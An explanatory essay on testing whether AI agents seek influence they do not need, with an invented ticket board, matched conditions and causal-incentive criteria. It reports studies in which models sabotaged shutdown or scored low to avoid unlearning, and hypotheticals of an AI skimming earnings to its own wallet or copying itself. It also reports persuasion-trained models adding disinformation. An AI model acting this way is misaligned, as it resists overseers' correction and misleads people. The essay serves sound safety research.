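# Testing whether AI agents seek influence for its own sake by offering influence the task does not need

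## The question the test answers

AI agents increasingly work in places where they meet other agents, such as shared message boards, code repositories and online marketplaces, and they can gather followers or allies there. Watching an agent do this is not enough to tell why it does it. The followers may help with the agent's job or serve some later purpose, or the agent may tend to collect influence wherever it can, whether or not it has a use for it. To test for this last possibility, researchers offer the agent influence that its task does not need and compare how often it takes that influence with how often it takes influence that helps with the task.

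The difficulty already arises outside the laboratory on Moltbook, a social network whose members are AI agents that post, comment and vote. Lee, Bu and colleagues (2026), in *Toward a Science of AI Agent Societies*, point out that Moltbook's public traces are not enough to determine how far the agents act on their own decisions and how far on their users' prompts. An agent may have a thousand followers because its user asked for them. Even if no user asked, the posts that win followers look the same whether or not the agent needs the followers for a task.

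### The terms

An *agent* is an AI system that takes a series of actions towards a goal. It is usually a language model with tools, such as one that reads a shop's customer emails, looks up the orders and issues refunds. *Influence* is the capacity to change what other agents or people do. An agent has influence over five other agents if they adopt whatever refund rule it proposes.

An *influence opportunity* is an available action that would increase the agent's influence, such as a command that puts the agent in charge of another agent's work queue. *Uptake* is either the share of runs in which the agent takes an influence opportunity or the average number it takes per run. Suppose the refund agent takes over at least one queue in 30 runs out of 100, and 90 queues in all. Its uptake is 30% by the first measure and 0.9 per run by the second. Together, these figures show that the takeovers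 are concentrated in a minority of runs, which average three each. The *task payoff* is the score or reward for the assigned task, such as one point for each correct refund.

The other two terms name motives. *Instrumental seeking* means seeking influence as a means to something else. *Instrumental Choices* (2026), a benchmark for behaviour such as resisting shutdown and acquiring resources, describes the general idea that certain goals are useful for a wide range of final goals. Influence is likely to be one of them, since a refund agent that directs other agents can clear its own queue faster. Instrumental seeking can also serve an aim outside the task. For example, an agent with a hidden aim of changing the shop's returns policy might collect allies today for a vote next month.

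*Seeking for its own sake* means seeking influence even when it serves no further goal of the agent's. With this tendency, the refund agent would keep taking over queues after the last refund had gone out, with no plan for them. Training that repeatedly rewards actions that gain influence might produce such a tendency. Words like "want" and "motive" here refer to whatever in the system makes it act this way across changing circumstances, without implying anything about feelings.

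### An invented example: the ticket board

In an invented example, an agent shares a message board with other agents. The board contains 20 support tickets, and the agent earns one point for each ticket it sorts correctly, for a maximum score of 20. The board also has a "recruit" command. Each use gains the agent one follower, another agent that will back its proposals in any vote on the board. The instructions neither ask the agent to recruit nor forbid it.

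The example has five versions. The last column gives the score of an agent that sorts all 20 tickets correctly and uses the side command four times.

| Version of the invented board | What the side command does | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Free and useless | Gains a follower; the score does not change | 20 |
| Useless and costly | Gains a follower; the score falls, here by one point | 16 |
| Useful | Gains a follower; the score rises by 0.5 points | 22 |
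| Decoy | Collects a badge instead of a follower; the score does not change | 20 |
| Expiry | Gains a follower; the board deletes all followers when the run ends | 20 |

In one version of the test, followers cannot sort tickets, votes do not affect the score, recruiting takes no time away from the work, and the agent knows all this. Influence is then *task-irrelevant*, meaning it has no effect on the task payoff, either in fact or as far as the agent can tell. This is harder to arrange than it sounds. The other version tests whether the agent will give up part of its score for followers that do not help with the task.

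The useful version is the comparison for the free version. It has the same tickets, command and followers, and differs only in the half point. Versions of one scenario that differ in a single feature are called *matched conditions*.

Some agents try every command they find, and the badge helps identify them. It is a *decoy option* that is as visible as recruiting and takes the same amount of resources, but brings no influence. If the invented agent collects badges as eagerly as followers, its recruiting is poor evidence that it is interested in followers. The last version is an *expiry condition*, in which the agent knows from the start that its followers will disappear when the run ends, so an agent that wanted them for a later job no longer has that reason to recruit.

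### Why asking the agent is not enough

The easiest way to learn about a model's motives is to ask it. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural Framework for Predicting and Understanding Loss of Control*, separate "intrinsic power preference" from "instrumental power pursuit", which is close to the distinction above. They measure the first by giving the model 1,000 multiple-choice items on how it would behave in scenarios with no obvious task, and counting the power-seeking answers. But a model's answers about itself can change with a single word. Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026), in *Did you lie?*, put 22 yes/no questions to Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta. It answered yes when they asked whether it had a hidden objective, and no when they asked about a secret objective. They also questioned a version of Llama that other researchers had trained to exploit flaws in the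 reward model, the system that scores answers during training. That version denied any such training. It also denied a hidden goal of gaining power over humanity, yet affirmed a secret objective to take over the world, which nobody had given it. An interviewer testing for a power preference could have got either result by choosing the wording. Newer models are more consistent. Llama falsely confessed to four traits on 17.5% to 20% of the relevant questions, while two recent Qwen models did so on 2.5% at most. But a model that was concealing a motive would also deny it consistently. Cooney and colleagues trained 13 models that discuss a hidden behaviour openly in their step-by-step reasoning and deny it in their answers.

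A model could also be honest but wrong about its motives, as people often are. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) recalls classic experiments in which participants confidently gave reasons for their choices that demonstrably had not caused them. The same survey finds mixed evidence that language models have any special access to their own inner states. Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) are more sceptical in *Can LLMs Introspect?*. They re-examined experiments in which models predicted labels that researchers had derived from the models' own internal activity, and found that simple classifiers with access only to the input did as well, so the models may not have needed introspection. Self-reports do carry some information. In *Motivation in Large Language Models* (2026), models chose between two tasks and then carried one out, and the tasks they chose had received motivation scores 12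 points higher, on average, in separate sessions. But in *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs*, Taubenfeld, Gekhman and colleagues (2026) found across 25 models that self-reported values predicted the models' advice poorly. Models that endorsed thinking before acting often recommended impulsive actions. Even a self-report that predicts which task a model will pick does not explain why the model picks it, which is what we need to know to identify a motive. According to *Mind the Gap* (2026), recent work has turned to watching what models choose in detailed scenarios because of such gaps between what models say and what they do.

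### Why one condition is not enough

A concerning action alone does not establish the motive, because it may have a benign cause such as confusion, as *Model Incrimination* stresses. Suppose the invented agent recruits four followers on the free board. It may want influence for its own sake, but it may equally be trying out commands, taking the command's presence as a hint that it should recruit, or saving followers for later. Recruiting on the useful board alone does not establish the motive either, because a diligent agent with no interest in followers would also recruit there. *SysAdmin* (2026), a test of power-seeking in AI agents, uses scenarios in which gaining power is advantageous but not strictly necessary for the goal. This design is sensible for studying instrumental seeking, but an agent that takes power in such a scenario still has a task-related reason for it. An agent that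 does not recruit on the costly board may still have the motive, since it may want followers a little but want points more.

Two investigations of apparent self-preservation show that testing a model under a single condition can be very misleading. Palisade Research, a group that studies risky AI behaviour, placed models partway through a set of maths problems and told them that asking for the next problem would trigger a shutdown. Some models sabotaged the shutdown, which looked like a survival drive. Google DeepMind's interpretability team, in *Self preservation or instruction ambiguity*, rebuilt the setting and made it explicit that obeying the shutdown took priority over finishing the maths. Gemini 2.5 Pro then complied in all 1,000 runs, and did so again when told that a newer model would replace it. Gerson Kroiz and Aditya Singh describe a similar reversal in *How to design environments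 for understanding model motives*. Their test documents stated that if the model DeepSeek R1 scored above 50% in arithmetic, it would be kept from deployment and sent for "unlearning". R1 scored at or below 50% in about 60% of runs, apparently because it had concluded that the user wanted a low score. After two different rewrites to clear up that confusion, the rate fell to 6.5% and 4.2%. Neither result rules out a weak preference for survival, but the first condition in each case had made it look like a strong one. A companion piece, *Why did my model do that?*, rates such changes to the prompt or setting as by far the most effective way to check a hypothesis about motive, but cautions that researchers have to work out what their change really altered. The R1 rewrites changed several things at once, which was enough to expose the confusion but would not show which change mattered. This is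 why the free and the useful ticket boards must differ in only one way.

### Why the answer matters

An agent that wants followers only for its task should stop recruiting when they no longer help with the task. On the invented board, such an agent would recruit when the half-point bonus is offered and stop when it is removed, so whoever sets the payoffs controls the behaviour. The DeepMind team saw something comparable with shutdown. Gemini 2.5 Pro and two OpenAI models complied every time when the instruction to shut down arrived after the maths was finished. An agent that wants influence for its own sake would go on recruiting after the bonus was removed, perhaps even if doing so lowered its score.

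The difference between seeking influence for its own sake and seeking it to complete a task may not show until the agent's circumstances change. *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model*, an essay on how training shapes AI motives, argues that different motives can produce identical behaviour in training and radically different outcomes in deployment. It draws a comparison with people, some of whom seek status more than others and so put more effort into titles, public recognition and social media followings. A model that scored well in training by recruiting helpers on every task might later be deployed on a task where helpers are useless or unwelcome. Its training record would not show whether it would stop recruiting them.

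Some doubt that the distinction matters this much. In the discussion under the DeepMind write-up, one critic argued that an agent can be dangerous without a lasting desire for power. If it concludes in each session that power helps with its current goal, it will still behave in broadly power-seeking ways. One of the investigators replied that a goal the model adopts from its instructions is easier to manage than one that persists across contexts, because a prompt can limit the first, while the second may override those limits. The critic's argument is strong when goals are open-ended, because more influence nearly always helps with them. Sorting 20 tickets is a small, bounded goal, and on the free board followers don't help with it. If the agent has no other use for followers, it should leave the command alone if it seeks influence only as a means, and recruit if it wants influence for its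 own sake.

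## Why an agent might come to want influence itself

The oldest reason to expect AI agents to seek influence is that it would help them reach their goals. In 2008 the computer scientist Steve Omohundro conjectured that superintelligent systems might gather a great deal of power for this reason. This explains why an agent would recruit helpers for a job, but not why it would recruit followers it has no use for. In 2024 Alex Turner, an AI safety researcher who did much to formalize the older idea, proposed that training can make an agent value power for its own sake. Others think such behavior can be explained without a new motive, or that a model may pick up ambition from the human characters it imitates.

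### Influence as a useful means

The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave Omohundro's idea its standard form in 2012 as the "instrumental convergence" thesis: because some means help with so many goals, many intelligent agents will probably pursue them. In 2021 Turner and colleagues published theorems meant to support this. They model an agent that moves between states and collects a reward in each, and they define the power of a state *s* as

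Power(*s*) = ((1 − γ)/γ) × E[V\*(*s*) − R(*s*)]

Here V\*(*s*) is the most reward the agent could collect from *s* onwards. Turner and colleagues subtract R(*s*), the reward for already being in *s*, because power concerns the future. E is the average over the reward functions the agent might have. The number γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much future rewards count, and the fraction in front keeps the result finite as γ approaches 1. A state has a lot of power if the agent can do well from there whatever it turns out to value.

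The theorems show that states with more options have at least as much power under most reward functions, where "most" means most ways of shuffling the rewards among the states. Suppose an agent must choose between a door to one room and a door to two rooms, then stay for good in the room it picks. The rooms are worth one, two and three points. There are six ways to assign these values, and in four of them the best room is behind the second door. Being shut down is like the single room behind the first door, so under most reward functions the agent does better by avoiding it.

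Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, argues that these results do not support the prediction, often drawn from them, that advanced AI will try to disempower humanity. The theorems concern keeping options open and avoiding shutdown, and an agent can do both without wanting to disempower anyone. The result of the counting is also easy to change. Thorstad imagines replacing the shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states where the agent counts sheep and can never leave. Dreamland offers more options than the rest of the world, so by the same counting most agents should go there. If a sensible agent would see that Dreamland is hardly different from being shut down, then counting states is a poor guide to what it will do.

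His last objection is that shuffled rewards reveal little about any actual agent. If you shuffled the values a kind person places on helping, robbing, blackmailing or murdering an old lady, most of the results would favour a crime, but that does not make the kind person likely to commit one. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, finds at least an element of truth in the claim that power is useful for most goals, but thinks it may have limited predictive value, partly because an agent's options cannot always be ranked by power. Turner later added a warning to *Seeking Power is Often Convergently Instrumental in MDPs*, his post presenting the theorems, that the post would probably harm readers' intuitions unless they understood that a trained system does not necessarily aim at its reward.

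Thorstad mainly disputes predictions of catastrophe, and his objections are much weaker against the modest claim that an agent will gather followers when they speed up its work. He accepts that people pursue money within limits, and agents could pursue followers in the same way. But on the classic account, an agent has no reason to collect followers who do nothing for its goals.

### Turner's argument from training

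Turner's 2024 argument starts from how developers train agents and does not require the agent to have any grand goal. It has six steps:

1. People will set up AI systems to complete tasks reliably and on their own.
2. Doing so will reinforce whatever behaviour completes tasks reliably.
3. Many tasks involve gaining power.
4. The AI will complete those tasks by gaining power.
5. Training will therefore reinforce power-gaining actions again and again.
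6. The reinforced "circuits", the parts of the network that drive those actions, may come to favour power for the AI itself as well as for the user's benefit.

The last step is the most uncertain, and Turner calls it "likely" in some places and "a decent chance" in others. The argument for it is that reward depends on what the AI does. On the useful version of the invented ticket board, one agent might recruit four followers because each adds half a point, while another recruits four because it recruits whenever it can. Both score 22, and training strengthens whatever led each agent to recruit. Their scores would differ on boards where recruiting loses points, since only the second agent would recruit there, but not on boards where recruiting has no effect on the score. Turner proposes feedback based on the model's internal activity, which might differ between the two motives even when the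 actions match.

A weak version of the tendency would be a nuisance. Turner imagines an AI that reserves a bit more computing power than it needs, negotiates too aggressively and skims some of its earnings into its own Bitcoin wallet. Each of these decisions, except the wallet, could look like an innocent mistake. An AI with a strong version might copy itself to another computer "just in case" and explain that this would help it serve the user.

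He made two predictions, which he admitted were vague. The first was that agents should be easier to steer towards power than towards other goals. The second was that, in situations unlike their training, agents should seek power in ways that do not seem to be part of a larger plan. Both predictions were about systems built within three years, and about one year of that period remains.

A means has turned into an end in at least one clear case, though in a much simpler system. Thorstad describes an experiment by Langosco di Langosco and colleagues in which an agent learned to open chests with keys. When the researchers put it in an environment with many keys, it collected keys and ignored the chests. Thorstad doubts that language models would make this mistake, since any current one can explain why hoarding keys is pointless. This is somewhat reassuring, but a model that can explain a mistake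 may still make it, just as the values a model endorses are a poor guide to the advice it gives.

### Branwen's reply

The writer Gwern Branwen replied that he saw no difference between Turner's "intrinsic" drive and ordinary instrumental seeking. He thought both predictions already seemed true of any flexible, capable agent. Language models are generally easy to steer, and much of what they do comes from useful habits rather than a larger plan.

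He also thought the behaviour in Turner's examples was desirable. An agent serving very many people will meet failing hardware, unexpected costs and strange requests, and it would be a bad agent if it gave up whenever something cost more than usual. It makes sense for the agent to keep some savings or buy a little spare computing power, even if it cannot say what for. Branwen compared this to buying insurance or adding checks to new code, which are usually unnecessary but sometimes are needed.

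Branwen also argued that even if some small part of the network "wants" power for itself, that part may only be how the agent carries out a sensible policy. At some level, every agent has to act without deliberating. A muscle, for example, contracts in response to a nerve signal without any reasoning of its own, and the movement still serves the person's purpose.

Turner's answer is available only in a commenter's paraphrase. He said that Branwen had his view backwards. In Turner's view, the circuits make the whole agent seek power, "just 'cuz". They are not little agents with their own desires, and they do not carry out a broader plan that calls for power. Branwen answered that he did not understand this, and the exchange ended there. Another commenter suggested that gaining power works so often that an AI may become biased towards it and seek too much, even when the best strategy does not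 need it. The commenter still called this instrumental, though an agent with such a bias might behave just as Turner expects.

No behavioural experiment can settle whether to call a blind habit a desire. Turner's second prediction also does little to separate the two accounts, because Branwen expects the same behaviour. But Turner and Branwen should disagree about an agent that knows its followers can never be useful. Suppose the agent on the invented board thinks there is a 2% chance of a surprise vote in which a follower would be worth five points. The follower is then worth 0.1 points on average, so a prudent agent would recruit if doing so lost it no points and decline if it lost it one. If there were no vote and no other use for followers, and the agent knew this, a prudent agent would have no reason to recruit, but one with the habit Turner describes might keep recruiting.

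### What rewarding influence does to a model

The fifth step of Turner's argument, that training strengthens whatever accompanies success, has good support. It even holds for behaviour that the reward ignores. Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, show that such side effects follow the Price equation, a formula from evolutionary biology. For a trait that can be read off a model's outputs, it reduces to

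change in the trait = Cov(ω, *s*)

where *s* is how much of the trait an output shows, ω is how many times more likely the output becomes after a training step, and Cov is the covariance, which is positive when the two tend to rise together. Imagine that the ticket agent recruits in half its runs, and that one training step makes those runs 1.2 times as likely and the others 0.8 times as likely. The covariance is 0.5 × 1.2 − 0.5 × 1 = 0.1, so recruiting rises from 50% to 60% of runs. This could happen even if only sorted tickets earned points, for example because the runs with recruiting also happened to have more careful sorting.

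Soubki and colleagues tested the formula on a very small language model learning multiple-choice arithmetic. Each question came with four options and another person's suggested answer, and the model earned reward only for correct answers. When the suggestions were right at least half the time during training, the model followed almost every wrong suggestion in later tests. Turner had used this kind of deference, known as sycophancy, as an analogy for his argument about power. The result shows that a model can keep a habit after it stops being useful. But following suggestions had been a good strategy in training, and nobody told the model that the later ones were wrong, so it may not have been ignoring any information it had.

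El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, rewarded influence directly. They trained two open models with about eight billion parameters each, Qwen and Llama, to win over simulated shoppers, voters and social media users. The model being trained wrote two competing messages about the same real product, candidate or news story. Another language model played 20 characters with different biographies, each of whom commented on the messages and picked a favourite. El and Zou then trained the first model on the message most characters preferred and the reasoning behind it. In a second method, they also trained it to predict the characters' comments.

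The training produced modest gains. With the second method, Qwen's social media posts beat those of its untrained version 57.5% of the time, while its sales pitches barely improved. Real people also preferred the trained Llama's product descriptions in 520 of 925 comparisons.

The models also became less honest, even though they were instructed to stay truthful. The share of Qwen's social media posts containing disinformation rose from 1.7% to 4.8%. In one case, the original article reported at least 78 deaths in a bombing, and the trained model wrote that 80 people had died. El and Zou checked each model for five kinds of harmful content, such as misrepresenting a product or encouraging unsafe behaviour, and the rate rose in nine of the ten comparisons. In the tenth, disinformation in Llama's social media posts fell from 7.8% to 5.5%, even though the posts won over their audience more often.

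Rewarding influence therefore made the models somewhat better at gaining it and, in most cases, less careful about how they did so. This doesn't show that they came to want influence, because winning the audience was the assigned task in every test. A model with no interest in influence beyond the task would have had the same reason to write persuasive messages. A more telling follow-up would give the trained and untrained models a job like ticket sorting, with an audience that didn't affect the score, and see whether the trained ones tried harder to win it over.

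Researchers could also study the training itself. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) introduces a way to measure which training pressures make a trait more common. Applying this method to recruiting might show whether the habit grew because recruiting earned reward or because it occurred alongside something else that did.

### Imitating ambitious people

An agent might also seek influence without any training that rewards doing so. Taylor (2026), in *Misguided power-seeking*, names two possible sources of non-instrumental power-seeking tendencies: reinforcement learning, as in Turner's argument, and "persona selection". The second could arise because language models learn from human writing, which is full of politicians, company founders and people chasing followers online. Later training and the prompt then affect which kind of character the model plays. If it plays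 an ambitious one, it may gather followers because such a character would, whether or not they help with the task.

A message board with a "recruit" command could easily suggest that kind of role, since people on social networks often collect followers with no particular use in mind. But models can also imitate considerate characters. When Thorstad asked GPT-4o to imagine being a superintelligent computer whose only aim was to cure cancer as fast as possible, it refused to give people tumours to speed up the research. So if agents seek influence because they are imitating a character, their influence-seeking should vary with the role, and imitation is no general reason to expect a lot of it.

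### What each account predicts for useless influence

Suppose the agent on the invented board knows that followers cannot help it now or later. On the classic account, it has no reason to recruit. If recruiting has no downside, the agent has no reason to avoid it either, so it may recruit now and then, about as often as it collects useless badges. It should stop as soon as gaining followers means losing points.

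Branwen's account predicts the same for an agent that is certain followers are useless. The predictions differ for an agent that is unsure, which should pick up followers when it has to give up little or nothing for them, in case they turn out to be useful. It should lose interest as it has to give up more, or once it learns that the board will delete the followers at the end of the run.

If Turner is right, the agent should keep recruiting even when it has no such doubts, and recruiting should be more common in agents whose training often rewarded gaining influence. We cannot infer from his argument how strong the habit would be, so we cannot use it to predict how many points the agent would give up for a follower.

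On the imitation account, an agent's behavior depends mostly on the character it is playing. The same model might recruit followers eagerly when the prompt casts it as an aspiring community leader but ignore the recruiting command when cast as a ticket-sorting tool, even though followers are of no use in either role.

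## Making influence irrelevant to the task

These predictions all assume that the agent has no use for its followers and knows it. An experimenter has to build a board where that is true, but followers can help with a task in ways the designer never considered. It helps to first define "no use" exactly.

### Zero effect on the score

Influence is irrelevant to the task if the agent's expected score is the same whether someone else sets its influence high or low. On the invented ticket board, with 50 followers as the high setting, this means

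E[score | do(followers = 50)] = E[score | do(followers = 0)]

E is the average over many runs. The "do" notation, from the computer scientist Judea Pearl, means that the experimenter sets the number of followers instead of letting the agent choose it. If the agent chose, it might recruit only when it finished sorting early. Runs with many followers would then have higher scores because the work had gone well, even if the followers did nothing.

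The definition applies to the followers, not to the command that gains them. On the costly board, the agent loses a point each time it recruits, but followers are still irrelevant because being given 50 of them would not change its score. On the free board, the command must also be harmless. If each use took up a turn that the agent needed for sorting, the board would be costly.

A zero average effect can also result from effects that cancel out. Suppose followers' suggestions gain the agent a point when tickets are hard, and their chatter loses it a point when tickets are easy. The average effect could be zero, but an agent that noticed the pattern would have good reason to recruit followers on hard tickets. Removing every link between followers and score is safer than balancing the links against each other.

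### The same idea in a diagram

*Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021) offers a way to find such links using causal influence diagrams. These show an agent's decision, the things it may affect, and the utility the agent is supposed to maximise, with arrows from causes to effects. For the useful board, one arrow runs from recruiting to followers and another from followers to score. The diagram for the free board has the first arrow but not the second.

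Everitt and colleagues say that an agent has an "instrumental control incentive" on a variable *X* if, for every optimal way of acting,

E[*U*(*X*(*d*))] ≠ E[*U*]

for some decision *d*. Here *U* is the utility, and *X*(*d*) is the value *X* would have had if the agent had chosen *d*. The left side is the average utility if *X* changed to that value and the decision had no other effects. Suppose the recruit command works at most four times per run. The best strategy on the useful board scores 22. If we change only the number of followers, to the zero that the agent would have had without recruiting, the score drops to 20, so there is an incentive to control followers. On the free board the same change leaves the score at 20.

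They prove that, whatever the numbers are, such an incentive is possible only if a path of arrows runs from the decision through *X* to the utility. If the path exists, some numbers would create an incentive, but the actual ones may not.

One of their examples is a system that recommends posts and earns reward for clicks. Posts change the user's opinions and opinions affect clicks, so the system has an incentive to manipulate opinions. The designers could remove this incentive by rewarding the system for the clicks that a separate model predicts from the user's original preferences. The prediction must not include the effect of earlier posts on the user, or the incentive returns. On the ticket board, the equivalent is to score only the labels that the agent itself enters, against an answer key that nobody on the board can change.

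The criterion does not cover side effects. An agent that politely answers questions might attract followers without any incentive to, which is a reason to count uses of the recruit command rather than followers. The method also requires the designer to know the causal links, and it cannot show how strong an incentive is. *Reasoning about Causality in Games* (2023) adds that work of this kind has covered only one agent making one decision. A designer can partly get around this by treating the agent's strategy for the whole run as a single decision and scripting the other agents so that they act as part of the environment.

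### What the agent is recruiting for

The diagram shows what an agent that cares only about its score has reason to do. After a test in which the agent has recruited, the experimenter has to work backwards to find out why. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott and colleagues, 2024) defines intention in a way that experiments can test. An agent intends to cause an outcome with its action if another action would be just as good for the agent, were that action guaranteed to cause the outcome too. In the paper's example, Bob burns down his garage for the insurance money and destroys Alice's car in the process. If Bob were going to get the money anyway, he would leave the garage alone, so he intended to get the money. If the car were going to be destroyed anyway, he would still light the fire, so he did not intend to destroy it.

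On the useful board, the experimenter could guarantee the agent four followers, whether or not it recruits. Alternatively, the experimenter could guarantee the two bonus points that four followers would earn, so that recruiting adds nothing to the score. The table shows what three invented agents should do.

| Why the agent recruits | Four followers guaranteed | Two bonus points guaranteed |
|---|---|---|
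| For the points | Stops | Stops |
| For the followers themselves | Stops | Continues |
| To try out the command | Continues | Continues |

Guaranteeing the points distinguishes an agent that seeks followers as an end from one that seeks them as a means to points. The useful board then becomes the free board with two points added to every score, so an offer of useless influence can reveal something about motive. Guaranteeing the followers would not make this distinction, because Ward and colleagues count the necessary steps towards an intended result as intended too. By their definition, an agent that recruits for points also intends to gain followers.

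Ward and colleagues prove that an agent can intend an outcome only if a path runs from its decision through the outcome to something it values. The criterion for incentives is the same, but an agent may value more than its score. If no path leads from followers to the score and the agent still recruits in order to have followers, it must value something besides the score. It may have another goal that followers serve, or it may value followers themselves.

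An agent may also have several reasons for recruiting followers. Ward and colleagues imagine that Alice gives to charity to help people, to look good and to reduce her taxes, but would keep the money if she got only one of these benefits. An agent might likewise recruit only when followers bring both points and influence. It would then stop recruiting on the free board, where followers bring no points, even though influence had been part of its reason.

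An experimenter can infer an agent's intentions from its behaviour by guaranteeing an outcome and watching whether the agent then acts differently. Ward and colleagues apply this to earlier experiments with CoinRun, a video game in which an agent crosses a level to reach a coin. One agent had trained only on levels with the coin at the far right. When researchers put the coin directly in front of this agent, it still ran to the end of the level, so getting the coin had not been its reason for running there. Another agent, which had trained with coins in many places, went for the coin.

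The method is less reliable for language models, because the experimenter usually has to guarantee the outcome in words, and those words may affect the model's behaviour in other ways. GPT-4 translated French instructions for making the explosive C-4, but refused when the user added that they already knew how to make it. Taken literally, the test implies that GPT-4 had intended to teach the user to make explosives. Ward and colleagues suggest that GPT-4 may not have recognised the instructions until the user said what they were for, or that mentioning the explosive made it give more weight to avoiding harm. Telling the ticket agent that followers are useless could similarly distort the test, by hinting that the experimenter disapproves of recruiting.

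### Facts, beliefs and other goals

Designers can easily confuse three claims: that followers do not affect the score, that the agent knows this, and that followers serve none of the agent's goals. An experimenter can make the first true and check the second, but for the third can only narrow down what other goals the agent might have. The scenarios in *SysAdmin* do not meet even the first condition, because extra power is useful in them.

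An agent's intentions depend on what it believes its actions will do. Ward and colleagues borrow a philosophers' example in which Louis is driving to his uncle's house to kill him, and is so nervous that he loses control of the car and runs over a pedestrian, who turns out to be the uncle. Louis wanted his uncle dead, but he did not intend to kill him by running over that pedestrian. Similarly, an agent that recruits followers because it wrongly thinks they will sort tickets is recruiting for the task.

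The hardest part is ruling out other goals that could explain the agent's behaviour. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, examined several common kinds of data for inferring an agent's reward and found that even unlimited data often fit more than one possible reward. The problem is worse when the agent makes mistakes. According to *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (2017), nobody can infer an agent's preferences from its behaviour without making assumptions about how it plans. An agent that recruits followers when they earn it no points may plan well and like having followers, or it may care only about points and plan badly.

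Some automated methods for inferring goals are prone to mistaking means for ends, the error this test is designed to avoid. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) explains that common methods tend to assign high reward to situations from which a person expects to do well later, even if those situations bring no immediate reward. A researcher who used such a method on an agent that gathers useful helpers could wrongly conclude that the agent values helpers for their own sake.

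The experimenter can still rule out particular goals. The expiry condition removes any reason to save followers for a later vote. If the agent might be trying to impress its user, the prompt can state that nobody will see how many followers it has. Each time the agent keeps recruiting after such a change, the explanation that it seeks influence for its own sake becomes more plausible, but there may always be a goal that nobody thought to remove.

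### Building the board

The prompt should state exactly how the agent earns points, because such details can greatly change its behavior. In *Cooperation Without Adaptation* (Huynh, Pham and colleagues, 2026), six copies of a model started with 40 units each and could pay into a shared pool over ten rounds. If the pool fell short of 120 units, the players risked losing whatever they had kept. In one version the risk was zero, so paying in helped nobody, yet four of the five models paid in anyway. With neutral wording that did not state a goal, Claude Haiku 4.5 paid in 18.0 units on average and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite paid in 19.9. When the researchers added that only the player's own final payoff mattered, these averages fell to 0.3 and 1.4. Grok 4.20 hardly changed, and still paid in 36.7 of its 40 units.

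A test of influence-seeking should not copy that added sentence. Telling an agent that only its score matters in effect tells it not to care about followers, which could suppress the motive being tested. Huynh and colleagues could not tell whether the sentence worked by making the goal clear or by pushing the models towards self-interest. The ticket prompt canState the rule without telling the agent what to value, by specifying that each correct ticket earns one point and that followers, badges and the order of sorting do not affect points. Listing followers with badges and sorting order makes them stand out less.

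Next, the designer has to cut the links by which followers could affect the score:

| Possible link | How to cut it |
|---|---|
| Followers sort tickets or suggest answers | Use scripted followers that cannot read tickets |
| Votes change the tickets or the scoring | Limit votes to matters outside the task |
| Recruiting uses up time | Do not count the command as a turn |
| Followers distract the agent | Do not let followers send it messages |
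| Followers remain for the next run | Reset the whole board between runs |

Even a small remaining link between influence and the task can matter. *MONA* (2025), which proposes training agents to optimise only one step ahead, uses Everitt and colleagues' criterion to show that ordinary reinforcement learning can give an agent an incentive to control every later state. A follower gained at the third ticket is therefore relevant if it could help with any of the remaining 17. Links between runs are also easy to miss. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) describes a coding benchmark that left the correct answers in the computer's memory, where agents could access them.

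But if the designer removes everything followers can do, there is no influence left to seek. Votes on the invented board could decide which topic the other agents discuss next, so followers would change what others do without changing anyone's score. The agent might care about the topic, so it is best to choose a dull one.

### Checking what the agent understands

*Nicer Than Humans* (2024), a study of language models playing the prisoner's dilemma, asked the models about the game's rules, history and current state to check that they understood it. An experimenter could similarly ask the ticket agent, "An agent sorts 15 tickets correctly and has 10 followers. What is its score?" The experimenter should ask this in separate runs, because it draws attention to followers and might reveal the purpose of the test. If many answers are wrong, the experimenter should rewrite the prompt.

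An agent can answer questions correctly and still not use the information when it acts. Huynh and colleagues asked 3,600 questions about the rules of their game, in separate calls that could not affect play, and the models got every one right. They also asked which of two strategies would earn more on average. When the risk was only 10%, three of the models almost always said, correctly, early in the game that paying nothing was better. They still paid in about 20 units, the same as when the risk was 90%. A very cautious player might do this. *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (Okcu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives three odder examples, in which a model correctly reported that a wall blocked its way and then tried to walk through it.

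Wrong answers are not conclusive either. *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (Sobotka, Karabag and Topcu, 2026) found that models' internal activity contained substantially more accurate information about the hidden state of a game than what they reported. Comprehension questions can reveal a confusing prompt, but an agent that answers them correctly and still recruits may be following a habit, as the models that paid into a useless pool may have been.

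### Checking that followers have no effect

Before testing a model, the experimenter can test the ticket board with scripted agents. Zhu and colleagues found that an agent that returned nothing passed 38% of the airline tasks in τ-bench, a customer-service benchmark, because some tasks were deliberately impossible and the scoring accepted an empty response. A script that only recruits followers should score zero, and one that enters every correct label should score 20 however many followers it has.

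A tougher script tries to exploit its followers. In an invented check, it sorts tickets with some random errors, asks its followers for help with each one and calls a vote whenever it can. The experimenter runs it 400 times with 50 followers and 400 times with none. The mean scores are 14.1 and 14.0, with a standard deviation of 1 in each group. The uncertainty in the difference is then

standard error = √(1²/400 + 1²/400) ≈ 0.07

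95% interval = 0.1 ± 1.96 × 0.07 ≈ −0.04 to 0.24

Before the check, the experimenter decided that a difference of less than 0.3 points in either direction would be too small to matter. The whole interval lies between −0.3 and 0.3, so the check passes.

This is a form of equivalence testing. *Equivalence Tests* (Lakens, 2017) describes the standard procedure, which uses two one-sided tests. Here, one tests whether the data rule out a true difference of 0.3 or more, and the other tests whether they rule out a difference of −0.3 or less. The observed difference is 2.8 standard errors below the upper limit and 5.7 above the lower one, both well beyond the 1.64 needed at the usual 5% level.

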